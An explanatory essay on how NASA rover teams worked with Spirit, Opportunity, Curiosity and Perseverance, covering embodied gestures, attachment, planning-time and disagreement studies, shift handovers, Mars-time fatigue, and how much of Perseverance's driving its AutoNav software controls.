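Early pictures of the rim showed bands of different colours. The scientists were careful to call this "banding" rather than "layering", which would have implied that wind or water had laid the material down in sheets. They had taken the pictures from too far away to know whether this had happened. The word "banding" kept the question open and made clear that they needed a better view.

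The team had to decide where Opportunity should stand to photograph the walls of a crater. Scientists marked an orbital image of the crater with possible paths and places from which the rover's panoramic camera could photograph the walls. They labelled these maps "draft" so that others would feel free to change them, put question marks where they needed more information, and revised the marks as the discussion went on. The finished annotations recorded what the team had agreed. Opportunity then drove around the rim taking pictures, which the team also used to look for a safe way in.

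At the daily meetings, scientists turned their arguments about geology into specific targets before the engineers wrote commands. They put red dots on rocks in a picture to show where they wanted infrared readings, and named each target so that the engineers would aim at the same rock.

### Learning what the rover can reach and survive

David Des Marais, one of the scientists Clancey interviewed, recalled that the team at first used engineering diagrams to work out whether the rover could reach a sample. They relied on the diagrams less as they "began to gain a sense of the [rover's] body". They developed this sense by requesting drives and measurements and seeing the results.

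Some found the change harder than others did. Michael Carr, who had worked on every Mars mission and spent his career looking at planets from above, was uncomfortable with how narrow the view was from the ground.

Scientists eventually learned to read even the distorted pictures from the rover's fish-eye cameras without correcting the distortion. They could judge what was near, what the arm could reach, and what was "RAT-able", or suitable for grinding with the Rock Abrasion Tool. They also came to see some paths in a picture as inviting and others as forbidding, because loose soil could trap the rover and cold or a low battery could stop it for good.

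No one person had all of this knowledge, and a scientist's sense that a rock was within reach was only the start of planning. When scientists wanted to grind a rock called Pot of Gold, its awkward shape could have damaged the tool. The tool's engineers worked out which angles were acceptable, and the rover planners used those angles to decide from which direction Spirit should approach.

### Acting out the rover

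Vertesi's 2012 article *Seeing like a Rover* examines how team members also used their own bodies to help decide where and how to move the robots. She watched a camera operator hold her hands up to her head, one for each of the rover's two panoramic cameras, and turn at the waist to work out how the rover would have to move to photograph a target. In meetings, scientists shifted their chairs around as if driving.

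Team members used a specific gesture to represent the rover's instrument arm. They raised the right upper arm to shoulder height, let the forearm hang at a right angle with the fist towards the floor, then swung the arm a little from side to side at the shoulder and forward at the elbow. A person's arm can do far more than the rover's, but someone who kept to the gesture's restricted movement could notice that a proposed reach was impossible before an engineer had to point it out.

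Vertesi calls this habit "technomorphism", the reverse of anthropomorphism, because people take on the machine's qualities instead of giving it human ones. She defines it as acquiring a sensibility to "what the rover might see, think, or feel" during a planned activity. Mirmalek, who did her fieldwork earlier, also describes scientists using their eyes, necks, arms and fingers to demonstrate a movement when they talked to the engineers who knew the instruments. She suggests reversing the usual picture of scientists speaking for a silent machine, with the people as the puppets.

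According to Vertesi, the gestures also helped to keep the group in order. Newcomers had to learn the right way to make them, and members recognised each other by it. A geologist and an engineer who shared little technical vocabulary could both see what a raised forearm meant, and could object to it. Because everyone acted out the same body, they also had to argue about the same set of possible movements. A rover can be in only one place, and a person who acted out a drive to the left gave the others a concrete proposal to accept or change. Mazzotti points to a picture that Vertesi reproduces from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, in which the king's body is made up of the bodies of his subjects.

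This explanation fits what the researchers saw, but a group that already gets along will also pick up shared gestures, so observing shared gestures alongside agreement cannot show how much the gestures contributed to it.

Some team members felt connected to the rovers even outside work. One scientist told Vertesi that their right wrist had suddenly seized up in the garden, and that they then learned at the planning meeting that Spirit's right front wheel was stuck. Another had shoulder surgery around the time that Opportunity's arm developed a stiff joint, and joked that it might be "some kind of subconscious thing". People on a large team have many aches, and they remember the ones that match a rover's faults. The stories are good evidence that these scientists identified strongly with the rovers, but not that the injuries and faults were linked.

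### Feeling present without a joystick

Rover scientists often said "we" and "here" about places on Mars. Chiappe and Vervaeke, who study cognition, find this puzzling because people usually begin to feel present in a distant place when they control a robot directly and see it respond at once. People lose this feeling if the delay exceeds about 200 milliseconds. A radio signal travels 60,000 kilometres in that time, so the robot can be at most 30,000 kilometres away for the signal to go out and back. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth.

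They answer that presence has levels. The lowest depends on fine, continuous adjustment, such as a hand makes when gripping a cup, which the rover team could not do. A higher level comes from successfully performing a particular action on a particular object, such as grinding a chosen rock, and the highest comes from forming long-term aims that the place allows. The team could reach both higher levels, even though each action took a day, because they imagined the action and later saw it done.

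JPL later built OnSight, a headset display that lets Curiosity's scientists walk through a three-dimensional model of the terrain and meet there as avatars. Many people on the mission have used it, but mostly alone and for less than 20 minutes at a time. They still do most of their work on ordinary screens, which show finer detail, and that detail was evidently more useful to them than a more vivid feeling of being on Mars.

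### Predictions, and the rover in the sandbox

People who felt present with the rover could still be wrong about it, and the team found out when the downlink arrived. Scientists who had asked for an observation had some idea of what the next pictures should show, and rover planners had simulated the movements. Instrument specialists then checked whether the measurement had worked. Chiappe and Vervaeke argue that people's sense of the rover improved as they learned to anticipate the results of their requests. Most skills develop this way, but their argument rests on interviews and observations rather than a count of right and wrong predictions.

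The mission's leaders encouraged scientists to tie their observations to hypotheses. On Opportunity's 25th sol, Clancey sat with 37 scientists while the chair of the Science Operations Working Group warned them against grinding rocks out of curiosity. The chair wanted them to discuss each use of the grinding tool "in terms of the specific scientific hypotheses that we're trying to test". But Clancey found that scientists arriving somewhere new often just wanted to find out what was there, much as a geologist on Earth might crack open a rock. Such observations taught the team about Mars but tested its understanding less, because a vague expectation is harder to get wrong.

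The team also had a test rover on Earth. In the months before the landings, scientists came to JPL for rehearsals of a few days each. They planned a sol, went home, and returned to pictures and other data from the rover, which had carried out their commands overnight in an indoor sandbox. Signs warned the scientists to stay out of the sandbox, so they did not touch this rover either.

Mirmalek noticed that these mornings felt flat. If the test rover failed to reach its target, engineers known as "the gremlins" moved it there. This kept the team from spending a short rehearsal stuck behind one rock, but it also meant a bad plan had no consequences. When a group could not settle how to approach a target, they sometimes agreed "to wait until it really happened". Some found the exercise "too pretend", and veterans of earlier missions assured the others that things always go wrong until they need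 to go right.

Mirmalek concludes that the scientists could not rehearse properly without the unpredictable rover on Mars, which she treats as a missing colleague. Her account also gives plainer reasons: the workrooms were unfinished until a few days before the first landing, the new software for managing the rovers' data still had bugs, and many scientists had no computer access. The gremlins alone could explain much of the boredom. Whichever reason mattered most, people learn little about a machine's limits if somebody quietly repairs every failure. The same would apply to training people on AI agents with staged tasks that always succeed.

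### Who is exploring Mars?

Steve Squyres wrote that his rover "was supposed to be a robot field geologist", and the comparison guided its design. The panoramic camera stands at about a person's height, a microscopic camera replaces the geologist's hand lens, and the grinding tool replaces the hammer. JPL told the public that each rover was the mechanical equivalent of a geologist walking on Mars. In 2006, Clancey heard a well-known astrobiologist go further and tell a conference that the robots "are really scientists".

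In his 2012 book *Working on Mars*, Clancey argues that calling the rovers robotic geologists is misleading because the people on Earth are doing the geology. They decide what they might learn from a rock and interpret the results, while the rover is a mobile laboratory that carries out their program. He writes that when the scientists say "The rover is exploring", they mean "We are exploring".

They can mean this because they project themselves into the machine. James Rice, a geologist on the team, described putting himself in the scene "with two boots on the ground". Clancey called this projection "constructive and arguably necessary" for fieldwork on another planet in an interview printed with a review of the book in *Astronomy Now* (Smith, 2013). A scientist has to imagine being on a steep slope, he said, unable to back up, with a camera a few centimetres from the rock.

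Clancey also explains why the scientists give the rover so much credit. They had trained in universities that reward individual achievement, then joined a mission where nobody could claim a discovery alone. The daily reports described what Spirit did and never mentioned what a particular chemist had suggested. Identifying with Spirit let them all share the credit equally, which Clancey believes made the loss of individual recognition easier to bear.

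In *Life among the MERtians*, a review of Clancey's book, Pyne doubts that anyone needs to imagine inhabiting a rover for the mission to count as exploration. Pyne, who has also written about the history of exploration, says that "exploration systems have replaced the individual explorer" and that a probe sent on a journey for knowledge explores whether or not a person imagines riding along. He suspects that Clancey insists on a human presence because people hope to live on Mars, and that nobody would bother to make the argument for a more distant world. Pyne discloses that he thinks Clancey badly misread some of his earlier work, so he is not a neutral reviewer, but his objection does not depend on that dispute.

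Chiappe and Vervaeke attribute the exploring to the whole system of scientists, engineers, software and rovers. Scientists chose the aims and targets, engineers specified the movements, and the rover carried them out, sometimes using software to find its own way around obstacles. This account describes the work more fully than Clancey's remark that the technology "simply does their bidding".

These writers all agree about who chose the rocks, so much of their dispute is over what "explore" means. Unlike "the rover explored," Clancey's "we explored" includes the people who selected the route, which is a practical advantage if a drive goes badly.

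### Twins, patients and colleagues

Mirmalek began her fieldwork with the common assumption that scientists are members of a team and rovers are its tools. She dropped it because the people around her did not talk or work that way.

Team members spoke of the rovers as relatives. They called Spirit and Opportunity "twins" with different temperaments. The names came from a NASA contest for schoolchildren, won by a girl who had once lived in an orphanage. Several male scientists compared watching a launch, or a rover rolling off its lander, to giving birth. Team members called a rover "he" or "she" and sometimes described it as sleepy, sad or lonely. Since the solar panels and batteries would eventually fail, they also talked about the rovers as dying patients. "The rovers land with a terminal disease," said Mark Adler, a mission manager, meaning that the team had to make the most of each day.

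Mirmalek came to think of the rovers as participants, and in her diagrams of the mission she moved them from the list of objects to the list of members. The team's working hours followed the Martian day, and each morning they waited to find out what the rovers had done. She is right that the rovers shaped the work far more than a hammer would, but that is not enough reason to count them as members. A storm can also set sailors' hours and surprise them without being part of the crew. The rovers' "moods" were faults, delays and low batteries, which engineers could investigate.

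Mirmalek's strongest evidence that the language could cause trouble comes from cases where people used it in place of a technical report. When someone said that a rover was sulking, she often could not tell whether the speaker was being playful, did not know what was wrong, or was covering up a problem. She suggests that this ambiguity was part of the appeal, because it let people who had built the rovers talk about uncertainty without saying that their technology might fail.

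Yet the same people dropped the language when they needed to. The engineers responsible for the Rock Abrasion Tool, or RAT, imitated a gnawing rat to amuse visitors, but Mirmalek never saw them do it while planning commands. If anyone described the tool as chipping or blasting rock rather than grinding it, the head of the company that made it corrected them at once. When Spirit developed a serious fault less than three weeks after landing, a journalist asked the mission manager how he felt, as a parent, about his sick child. The manager firmly refused to discuss the rover as his child.

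Mirmalek reads this refusal as self-protection, since a broken machine reflects less badly on its makers than a neglected child does on its parents. The refusal also supports Clancey's statement in the *Astronomy Now* interview that scientists were "never in the least bit confused" about the difference between personal expression and science. He compared their feeling for the rovers to affection for an old car kept running for years. "Never" is a strong claim to base on six interviews and his own observations, but the cases Mirmalek describes mostly support it.

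### Did attachment help?

There are good reasons to think that feeling connected to a rover helps people work with it. People who cared about the rovers kept attending to them for years, through long stretches of repetitive work. Chiappe and Vervaeke also point to laboratory experiments in which people notice and remember information better when it relates to themselves, so a scientist who thinks of a wheel as "my" wheel may be quicker to spot the rock in front of it. However, nobody ran those experiments on rover teams.

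Identifying with the rover can also mislead people where a human body differs from the machine. A person can easily lift an arm while crossing a rock, but this was too risky for Opportunity on the 2013 shift. Scientists regularly began with "If I was there, my next step would be", and then had to break that step into commands for a machine that, by Squyres's estimate, needed a day to do what a person does in 30 seconds. Gestures also can't show how much charge a plan will leave in the battery. Engineers used calculations and simulations to catch the problems that scientists missed by imagining themselves as the rover.

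Attachment might also have made the team too cautious. As winter approached, Spirit's scientists argued over which way to drive around a low rock formation called Home Plate. Rice wanted to go counter-clockwise, and remembered the debate as probably the most wrenching of Spirit's mission. His colleague Nathalie Cabrol was frustrated at having to leave the best rocks they had found, but said that if they did not reach a safe place, "we're going to die". The team went clockwise, mainly for safety. Fear for a rover they loved may have influenced them, but so may the falling power supply and the risk of getting stuck in shadow, which would have worried even a team with no attachment to Spirit. The team could try only one route before that winter, so nobody can say what they lost by being cautious.

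The fieldwork records how people calibrated a picture, acted out a rover's reach or corrected a colleague's description, in detail that no survey would capture. But it has no second team for comparison, and both rovers far outlasted their planned missions, so almost any habit would look sensible. Vertesi also focuses on routine work, so there are fewer cases where the team's sense of the rover turned out to be wrong.

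Chiappe and Vervaeke propose laboratory simulations like those researchers already use to study air traffic controllers, with questionnaires that measure participants' sense of presence and how strongly they identify with the machine. In such a study, researchers could teach some teams to act out a robot's movements, give others only diagrams, and count how many impossible commands each group sends.

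## Measurements of planning time, shifts and handovers

The 2004 mission left daily schedules and a file of every activity the scientists planned, and visiting researchers recorded hundreds of hours of video. Psychologists have used these records to measure how fast Spirit and Opportunity's scientists planned, how much they reused and how often they disagreed. Other researchers, including some mission staff, have added figures on staffing, handovers and fatigue.

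### How planning time fell by about three-quarters

At first, JPL scheduled 8.5 hours a day for the scientists to study new data and decide what a rover should do next. This was ambitious, because teams on similar missions had taken two or three days to prepare one day's commands. By sol 85, the scientists for both rovers took only 2 to 2.5 hours to plan. *What Changes When a Large Team Becomes More Expert* (Schunn, Tollinger and Vera, 2006) analysed this change, and *Reuse and Recycle* (Paletz, Kim and colleagues, 2013) examined it again.

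The 8.5 hours covered formal meetings and the less structured time between them, when people looked at pictures and discussed ideas. Managers shortened or merged some meetings, but much of the saving came from cutting the time between them. These figures come from the official schedules, which don't show whether scientists also worked on the plan at other times, such as over dinner. Managers cut the schedules in steps as they saw that the team needed less time. *Uncovering Uncertainty through Disagreement* (Paletz, Chan and Schunn, 2016) notes, for instance, that one rover's shift dropped from 6 hours to 4.5 on sol 51.

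Easier work does not seem to explain the time the team saved. As the season changed and sunlight weakened, the power the rovers used fell by 31 to 34 per cent between the first and second halves of the 90 sols, so the scientists had less power to share out. Before the landings they had defined five types of day, such as a panorama or a drive. The easier types did not become more common, and on one rover the harder types did. Scientists expressed less uncertainty about planning as the weeks passed, because they were getting to know the rover. They expressed about as much uncertainty as before about what the data meant, because each new stretch of ground raised new questions.

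Better tools also helped shorten planning. *From Prime to Extended Mission* (Mishkin and Laubach, 2006) reports that the whole overnight process shrank from about 18 hours to about 11, and credits new software, experience and reusable command sequences. *Choosing Mars-Time* (Bass, Wales and Shalin, 2004) reports a drop from 19 hours to an average of 8 by the start of the extended mission. Software and experience improved together, so these totals cannot show how much each contributed.

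### Old activities and new ones

A team can get faster at a task by repeating it, and psychologists call this skill at doing familiar tasks quickly "routine expertise". People with "adaptive expertise" can also tell when the usual method won't work, and change it. Paletz and colleagues cite a small experiment in which business consultants solved unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant better than restaurant managers did, because the managers relied too much on their own experience.

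Paletz and colleagues took three measures from the activity files to find out which kind of expertise the rover scientists were gaining. An activity was one use of an instrument with all its settings, such as a picture taken through the red filter in a given direction.

- Novelty was the number of activities per sol that the team had never planned before. The average was 19.
- Routine expertise was the number of activities that the team reused with exactly the same settings. The average was 36.
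- Adaptive expertise was the spread in the ages of those reused activities, expressed as a standard deviation. The average was 10 sols.

Suppose the team reuses four activities. If they are 1, 1, 2 and 2 sols old, the standard deviation of their ages is half a sol, and the scientists probably copied a recent plan. If they are 1, 10, 25 and 40 sols old, the standard deviation is about 15 sols, which suggests that somebody searched the archive for activities that suited the day.

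The data covered 132 days of planning across the two rovers. Reuse rose until about sol 50 and then levelled off, while the spread of ages kept rising to the end. Novelty went up and down without a trend. The researchers described these patterns with ARIMA, a family of statistical models that relate each value in a series to earlier ones. For both reuse and the spread of ages, the best model had this form:

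y(t) − y(t−1) = d + a(t) + θ·a(t−1)

Here y(t) is the day's value, d is a steady gain, and a(t) is the part of the value that the model cannot predict. For reuse, d was 0.26, or roughly one more activity every four days, and θ was −0.75, so about three-quarters of any sudden jump disappeared the next day and a quarter lasted. The spread of ages behaved much the same way, with a gain of 0.28 sols and a θ of −0.80. The best model for novelty was an average plus random variation.

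The analysis gives good evidence that reuse and the spread of ages grew over the mission rather than just fluctuating. The researchers left planning time out of their models because managers had set the length of the meetings, so the analysis cannot show that this growth made planning faster. They also tested whether any of the three measures predicted either of the others one or two days later, and found no significant link. They conclude that the three are distinct, though a weak link could easily go undetected in 132 days of data.

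The measure of adaptive expertise also has a weakness, because the possible spread grows with the archive. On sol 5, for example, nobody can reuse an activity from 40 sols ago. The researchers reply that choosing at random from all past activities would have produced about twice the spread they observed. This shows that the scientists chose selectively, but a team's spread could still rise as its archive grew, even if its habits never changed.

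Paletz and colleagues suggest measuring software teams in a similar way, by counting new and reused lines of code. When an AI agent writes most of the code, these counts would measure the agent's output more than the skill of the people supervising it.

### Disagreements that lasted a minute

Researchers who visited the mission in 2004 put video cameras on top of the scientists' shared screens. In *Intragroup Conflict Under the Microscope*, Paletz, Schunn and Kim (2011) analysed about 11 hours of informal conversation from these recordings, among two to ten people at a time. They left out the formal meetings, where people mostly took turns presenting and real discussion was rare. Some of the arguing that made agreement in meetings possible may therefore have happened earlier, at the workstations.

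Pairs of coders marked every statement that contradicted something a colleague had said. They found 121 disagreements, typically three statements long. The talk was divided into stretches of roughly a minute, and 17 per cent of these contained at least one disagreement. Of the disagreements, 39 per cent were about how to organise the work, 38 per cent were about what the rover should do, 21 per cent were about the science and only 3 per cent were personal.

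Irritation or another negative emotion arose in 24 per cent of the disagreements. The scientists settled 49 per cent of the disagreements within about a minute, nearly always because one person accepted the other's view. When someone showed negative emotion, the odds of a quick settlement were about a third as high.

This fits what team members said about getting along well, but people rarely insult colleagues in a shared room while being filmed. The researchers also warn that their choice of clips probably missed personal conflicts.

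The odds of an argument about how to organise the work fell after sol 50 to 28 per cent of their earlier level. Such arguments were also rarer on Opportunity, which found evidence of past water early, than on Spirit, which had an early fault. Disagreements about science and about the rover's plans did not differ significantly between the two periods or the two rovers. The scientists seem to have settled how to organise their work while continuing to disagree about its content.

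Paletz and colleagues (2016) examined what people said just after a disagreement in the same conversations. People expressed more uncertainty after disagreeing about rover planning. They also did so after disagreeing about science, but only early in the mission. The researchers suggest that an objection can reveal that colleagues have been assuming different things. If so, an objection can help even when it is wrong, because the group learns what it does not know.

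When uncertainty came first, fewer disagreements followed. The researchers argue that this rules out a third factor behind both, but a hard problem could still prompt an objection first and doubts soon afterwards. The study also did not measure whether the plans improved.

### Three shifts, and what to tell the next one

About 300 people worked on surface operations for Spirit and Opportunity, compared with 178 for Pathfinder, according to Parke and Mishkin. The later mission had three shifts, one more than Pathfinder. A downlink shift studied the new data, and two uplink shifts turned the team's decisions into commands. So many of the people who knew most about the rover's condition had gone home before the commands were ready.

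Handovers, in which one shift or person passes responsibility and knowledge to the next, have contributed to serious accidents elsewhere. Parke and Mishkin cite the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, and a 1991 airliner crash in Texas that killed 14. They also cite a study of American air traffic control in which a quarter of errors came within 15 minutes of one controller briefing the next. If controllers worked one-hour turns, that share would be expected by chance, so it suggests a problem with handovers only if their turns were longer.

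The guidelines that Parke and Mishkin reviewed all recommend face-to-face handovers, preferably with a written checklist. The person arriving can ask questions and rephrase the information, which exposes misunderstandings. In aircraft maintenance, this method led to fewer errors than written notes combined with messages passed through a supervisor. Parke and Mishkin add in their own checklist that handovers should take longer when somebody is new, has been away for a few days, or faces an abnormal situation.

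They also recommend that a handover convey problems, hypotheses and the reasons for planned actions, as well as events. People organise what they remember around goals, so a bare list of events is hard to use. In two studies of nurses, the next shift got a less accurate picture from lists than from accounts of the problems, their suspected causes and the staff's goals.

If a drive ended three metres short of a rock, a list would record the distance. A fuller handover would also include that the engineers suspect loose soil but have not ruled out a wheel fault, and that the scientists wanted to compare this rock with one they had already measured. The next shift could then try a different approach, or a similar rock nearby, and still serve the purpose of the drive.

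On Spirit and Opportunity, much of the handover between shifts took place in the Science Operations Working Group's meeting. The downlink shift first briefed the arriving uplink shift, and most of both shifts then attended the meeting, which is why it drew about 66 people. The uplink staff heard about the rover's condition twice and also learned why the scientists wanted each observation. The downlink staff went home knowing what the next sol's data should show.

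Later, the two uplink shifts met for an hour to review the plan. This handover came shortly before the commands were due to be sent, so a misunderstanding could do real damage, but it also gave people who had not built the plan a chance to spot mistakes. The original schedule had no overlap between the last shift and the next downlink shift. Bass and colleagues report that managers found this unacceptable and positioned key staff so that every handover was face to face.

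Parke and Mishkin judge these arrangements against good practice in other industries but do not count the rover team's mistakes. Both were close to the mission, since Parke had advised it on handovers and Mishkin worked at JPL.

Intent proved harder to write down than to discuss. *Communicating Intent for Planning and Scheduling Tasks*, by Shalin, Wales and Bass, describes a form they helped design for scientists' requests. The engineers who implemented a request might have little contact with the scientist who made it, and might have to change it to fit the rest of the plan. The form therefore asked separately for the request's immediate purpose, such as finding the size of soil particles, and the scientific hypothesis behind it.

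In a 2002 field test, the science groups had little training, and only one of the five regularly filled in these fields. Even that group, the atmospheric scientists, mixed up purposes and methods. One entry under "purpose" read "aerosol properties anti-Sun", which combines what they wanted to learn with where to point the instrument. The designers had removed the form's separate field for methods because an earlier version of the field confused people, and they later put it back.

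Shalin and colleagues point out that people tell a rover exactly what to do, whereas an AI agent's user usually states only a purpose. The agent has no access to the reasons some methods are unacceptable unless somebody writes them down.

### Five sols of talk on Perseverance

*Soft Skills for Hard Missions* (Chan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) counted how often members of a newer team explained such reasons to each other. Five researchers observed Perseverance's planning over five sols, about two years after the rover began work. Working in pairs, they wrote down what people in key roles said about the tactical and long-term plans. They logged 1,085 behaviours from about 45 people and discarded about 500 as irrelevant, such as sentences repeated for a colleague who had not heard. They sorted the remaining 585 into 19 skills, which they grouped into four functions.

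| Function | Share of coded behaviours | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency Optimizers | 38.7% | Pointed out limits and deadlines, narrowed the options, double-checked changes |
| Bridge Builders | 22.6% | Explained the motives for decisions, arranged compromises between scientists and engineers |
| Vibe Dispatchers | 19.8% | Judged the mood, asked for consensus, acknowledged opinions or voiced dissent |
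| Corporate Knowledge Gluers | 18.9% | Updated colleagues who had been away, clarified aims, explained risks and how tools worked |

The largest group of behaviours kept the plan moving towards its deadline. But well over a third of the coded talk helped colleagues understand each other or catch up on what they had missed, even though the mission had long-established procedures. Little of this work would be visible in the finished plans.

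The shares measure only how often people did something, which is a poor guide to its importance. One warning about a dangerous slope could matter more than twenty reminders about the time. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a process requiring a lot of this kind of talk may need redesigning, so frequent clarification could reflect either skilled colleagues or a confusing meeting. Five sols of data from one experienced team cannot show which behaviours go with better work. The researchers propose comparing teams at different stages to find out.

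### What living on Mars time cost

Spirit and Opportunity's tactical staff worked on Mars time, starting 39 minutes later each day so that they could plan while the rovers were inactive during the Martian night. Somebody who started at noon on Monday started at 12:39 on Tuesday, and was back to starting around noon after about five weeks.

JPL chose this schedule after scoring the options out of 1,000 points. Achieving the mission's full return was worth 400, and staff morale and other human factors were worth 100 each. Mars time scored well because the team could send new commands every sol and respond quickly to problems. With a single eight-hour shift on Earth time, nobody would have been watching the rover for up to 16 hours a day. Mars time scored worse on how long people could keep it up.

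For *The Effects of the Mars Exploration Rovers (MER) Work Schedule Regime*, DeRoshia, Colletti and Mallis (2008) followed 22 people at JPL in 2004, using activity monitors and participants' own reports. Shifts grew longer, and people slept less and spent less time in bed. A pronounced 12-hour cycle also appeared in their daily activity.

Bass and colleagues, who worked on Mars time themselves, write that one tired team member walked into a wall and was injured, and another reported falling asleep at the entrance to a freeway. People lost track of the time after a few days off, and the watches that kept Mars time had no alarms. Free ice cream was always available, and some staff ate three to five bars a day.

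Scientists who had moved to Pasadena for the mission generally coped better than local staff, who still had to look after their families and attend ordinary daytime meetings.

Mirmalek argues that Mars time was one of the mission's central problems, even though people credited it with the mission's success. In her view, planners treated time as something they could reset by moving a clock forward, and ignored how time depends on the relationship between the body and its surroundings. People who could not keep up then appeared to be the problem, which she calls "the stigma of being human".

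Bass and colleagues' account supports much of this. They report that working on Mars time was a "badge of honor" and that people who were unwilling to do it seemed less committed. The planners consulted sleep specialists and provided blackout curtains and places to nap. These measures helped people endure the schedule but did not change it.

According to Bass and colleagues, the mission could also have removed much of the need for Mars time by training each person in both downlink and uplink work, if there had been time to do so. Staff could then have kept regular hours on Earth and done whichever job the rover needed when they arrived.

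The team returned to a form of Earth time after about 90 sols. New data then sometimes arrived too late for the day's planning, so the scientists had to plan two sols ahead and make more generic requests. When something exciting turned up, they went partly back to Mars time.

To limit fatigue on the later Curiosity mission, NASA capped Mars time at three months and scheduled no more than four working days in a row, as Scientific American's *Step into the Twilight Zone* reports. When the rover was behind schedule, officials wanted to extend Mars time but let the staff vote, and the staff refused.

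### The errors that researchers did not count

Fatigue impairs judgement, so a tired team should make more mistakes, but the studies of Mars time do not report how often teams sent faulty commands. Almost no research on rover teams links any practice to an error rate. The best evidence that good handovers prevent errors comes from aircraft maintenance and other industries.

A first step would be to log every faulty command and near miss, with its time and the shift responsible. Such a log for 2004 would still be hard to interpret, because within a few months the team gained experience and better software, reduced its handovers and stopped working on Mars time. The team on a current mission could change one practice at a time. For example, staff could add the reason for each planned activity to their handover notes in alternate weeks, and reviewers could count the commands they sent back for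 correction each week.

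## Mission records of decisions handed to software

Perseverance's own software now chooses the path for most of the distance the rover drives, picks some scientific targets and decides when activities start. Making such decisions on the rover, without waiting for Earth, is called onboard autonomy. Claude planned most of the route for two drives in December 2025, but it did so on Earth.

### The hours Curiosity did not use

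Before JPL handed more decisions to software, some of its engineers estimated how much productivity the rover lost while waiting for people. Gaines, Doran and colleagues (*Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, 2016) examined three of Curiosity's science campaigns, covering 67 sols in 2014 and 2015. They reviewed plans, operations reports and rover data, and interviewed 13 members of the mission: five scientists, three rover planners and five of the engineers who led the planning shifts.

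Curiosity had enough spare power and idle waking time for an estimated 72, 62 and 70 more hours of work in the three campaigns, or about three hours a sol, so energy was not the limit.

Much of the loss came from "restricted sols", when data arrived too late for a team working on Earth time to use them in planning the next sol. On such a sol the team usually avoided activities, such as another drive, that would upset the following plan. In the campaign at Pahrump Hills, seven of the nine planning shifts were restricted. The rover made real progress towards a campaign's aims on 35 of the 67 sols. On another 12, it had driven somewhere new and could do little of value until people had looked at the pictures.

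Gaines and colleagues list the decisions that Curiosity had to wait for people to make. People chose the rocks to measure, planned the next drive, judged whether the rover stood firmly enough to use its arm, and decided what to do when an activity failed. They also noticed surprises, such as the high silica readings at Marias Pass, which led the team to send the rover back to ground it had already left. Engineers also allowed extra minutes for each activity in case it ran long, and the rover sat idle for any minutes left over.

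The hours are an estimate of what the rover could have done, and some of that work might have had little scientific value. The study also left out campaigns to collect samples. The researchers were already looking for ways to improve the rover's software, so they had some interest in finding problems that software could solve. But their interviewees also named problems that no onboard program would solve, such as part-time scientists losing track of the mission and poor communication between roles.

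### How Perseverance chooses a path

Perseverance's self-driving system, AutoNav, removes part of the wait by letting the rover cross ground that nobody on Earth has seen up close. Rover planners set the waypoints and mark areas that the rover must avoid. Between waypoints, the software works in a loop:

1. It builds a height map of the ground from pairs of pictures, as *Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (2020) describes.
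2. It ranks a list of possible paths towards the goal.
3. It checks the best-ranked paths for safety. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), this step estimates the highest and lowest position that each wheel could take on the ground and tests the path against the worst combination.
4. The rover follows a path that passes, takes more pictures and repeats the process.

If none of the top-ranked paths passes, the software checks the rest of the list, which takes much longer. If it finds no path, the rover stops and people take over. A second computer processes the images in milliseconds, so Perseverance can do all this while driving. Earlier rovers had far less computing power for this.

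In the final test of the system, on sol 122, the team put the goal about 30 metres away, behind a rock, so that the rover could not drive straight to it. *MLNav* (2022) reports that the rover found its way round. It later crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field half a kilometre wide, in about a third of the time other NASA rovers would have needed, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars*.

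Planners can also find out afterwards why the rover took the route it did. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows how a program called Caspian replays a drive with the paths the software evaluated at each moment. The replay resembles an AI agent's trace, but drawn on a map.

### What "90 per cent autonomous" includes

NASA JPL reports that by October 2026 Perseverance had used its AutoNav software to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of the distance it had driven, compared with about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) gives Curiosity's autonomous share as 6.2 per cent.

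"Evaluate" is the important word. Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission*, break down the rover's first 30 kilometres by the freedom that the software had:

| What the software could do | Share of distance |
|---|---|
| Map the ground and steer around hazards | 75.1% |
| Map the ground and stop before a hazard, but not steer around it | 0.6% |
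| Map the ground while the rover followed the path from Earth regardless | 15.3% |
| No mapping; the rover followed the path from Earth | about 9% |

The first three rows add up to the usual figure of just over 90 per cent. For about a sixth of that "autonomous" distance, the software examined the ground but had no control over where the rover went. *Roving on the Edge*, a newer paper by the same team (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026), puts the share driven with full freedom to steer at 75.3 per cent as of December 2025. That is still an enormous change from Spirit and Opportunity.

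Measuring autonomous driving as a share of distance also gives most weight to long drives over open ground. People steered Perseverance through some of the terrain that gave AutoNav the most trouble, where a few metres could take more thought than a hundred metres elsewhere. Curiosity's share is low because of worn wheels as well as weaker software. In an earlier paper also called *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*, Gaines, Anderson and colleagues explain that concern about wheel wear made the team reluctant to let the rover drive itself into unseen terrain.

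### Where people moved the limits

When Perseverance landed, AutoNav was limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less. Engineers had based this limit on the worst performance of a Curiosity test rover in pure sand. The limit caused few problems for three years. Then, for two months between March and May 2024, the rover was on ground so steep or rocky that AutoNav could not find a way through, and people had to direct every drive.

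Engineers reviewed AutoNav's settings and ran many randomised simulations to check that changes such as a higher tilt limit would not make it perform worse. Maimone and colleagues report that the resulting software reached the rover in August 2025 with 14 changes to how it drives and locates itself. Before such an update, approvers are asked at a review meeting whether they accept it, much as people at the science meeting were asked about a plan. This time, testing was unfinished because other engineers had taken wheel motors from the test rover on Earth for an endurance test. The project sent the software anyway but left the unfinished features switched off. Testing was still under way months later, partly for lack of staff. Twenty-five people had left the robotics team in a little over a year, and because of budget cuts only 40 per cent of them were replaced.

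AutoNav also has a weakness that a higher limit cannot fix. It judges ground by its shape, and *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape does not fully predict how the wheels will slip or how the soil will give way. People can make the same mistake. The team expected a slope called Summerland Trail to be simple because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground rovers had crossed before. The soil was so loose that drives repeatedly ended early, and rover planners resorted to driving across the slope, backwards, or both.

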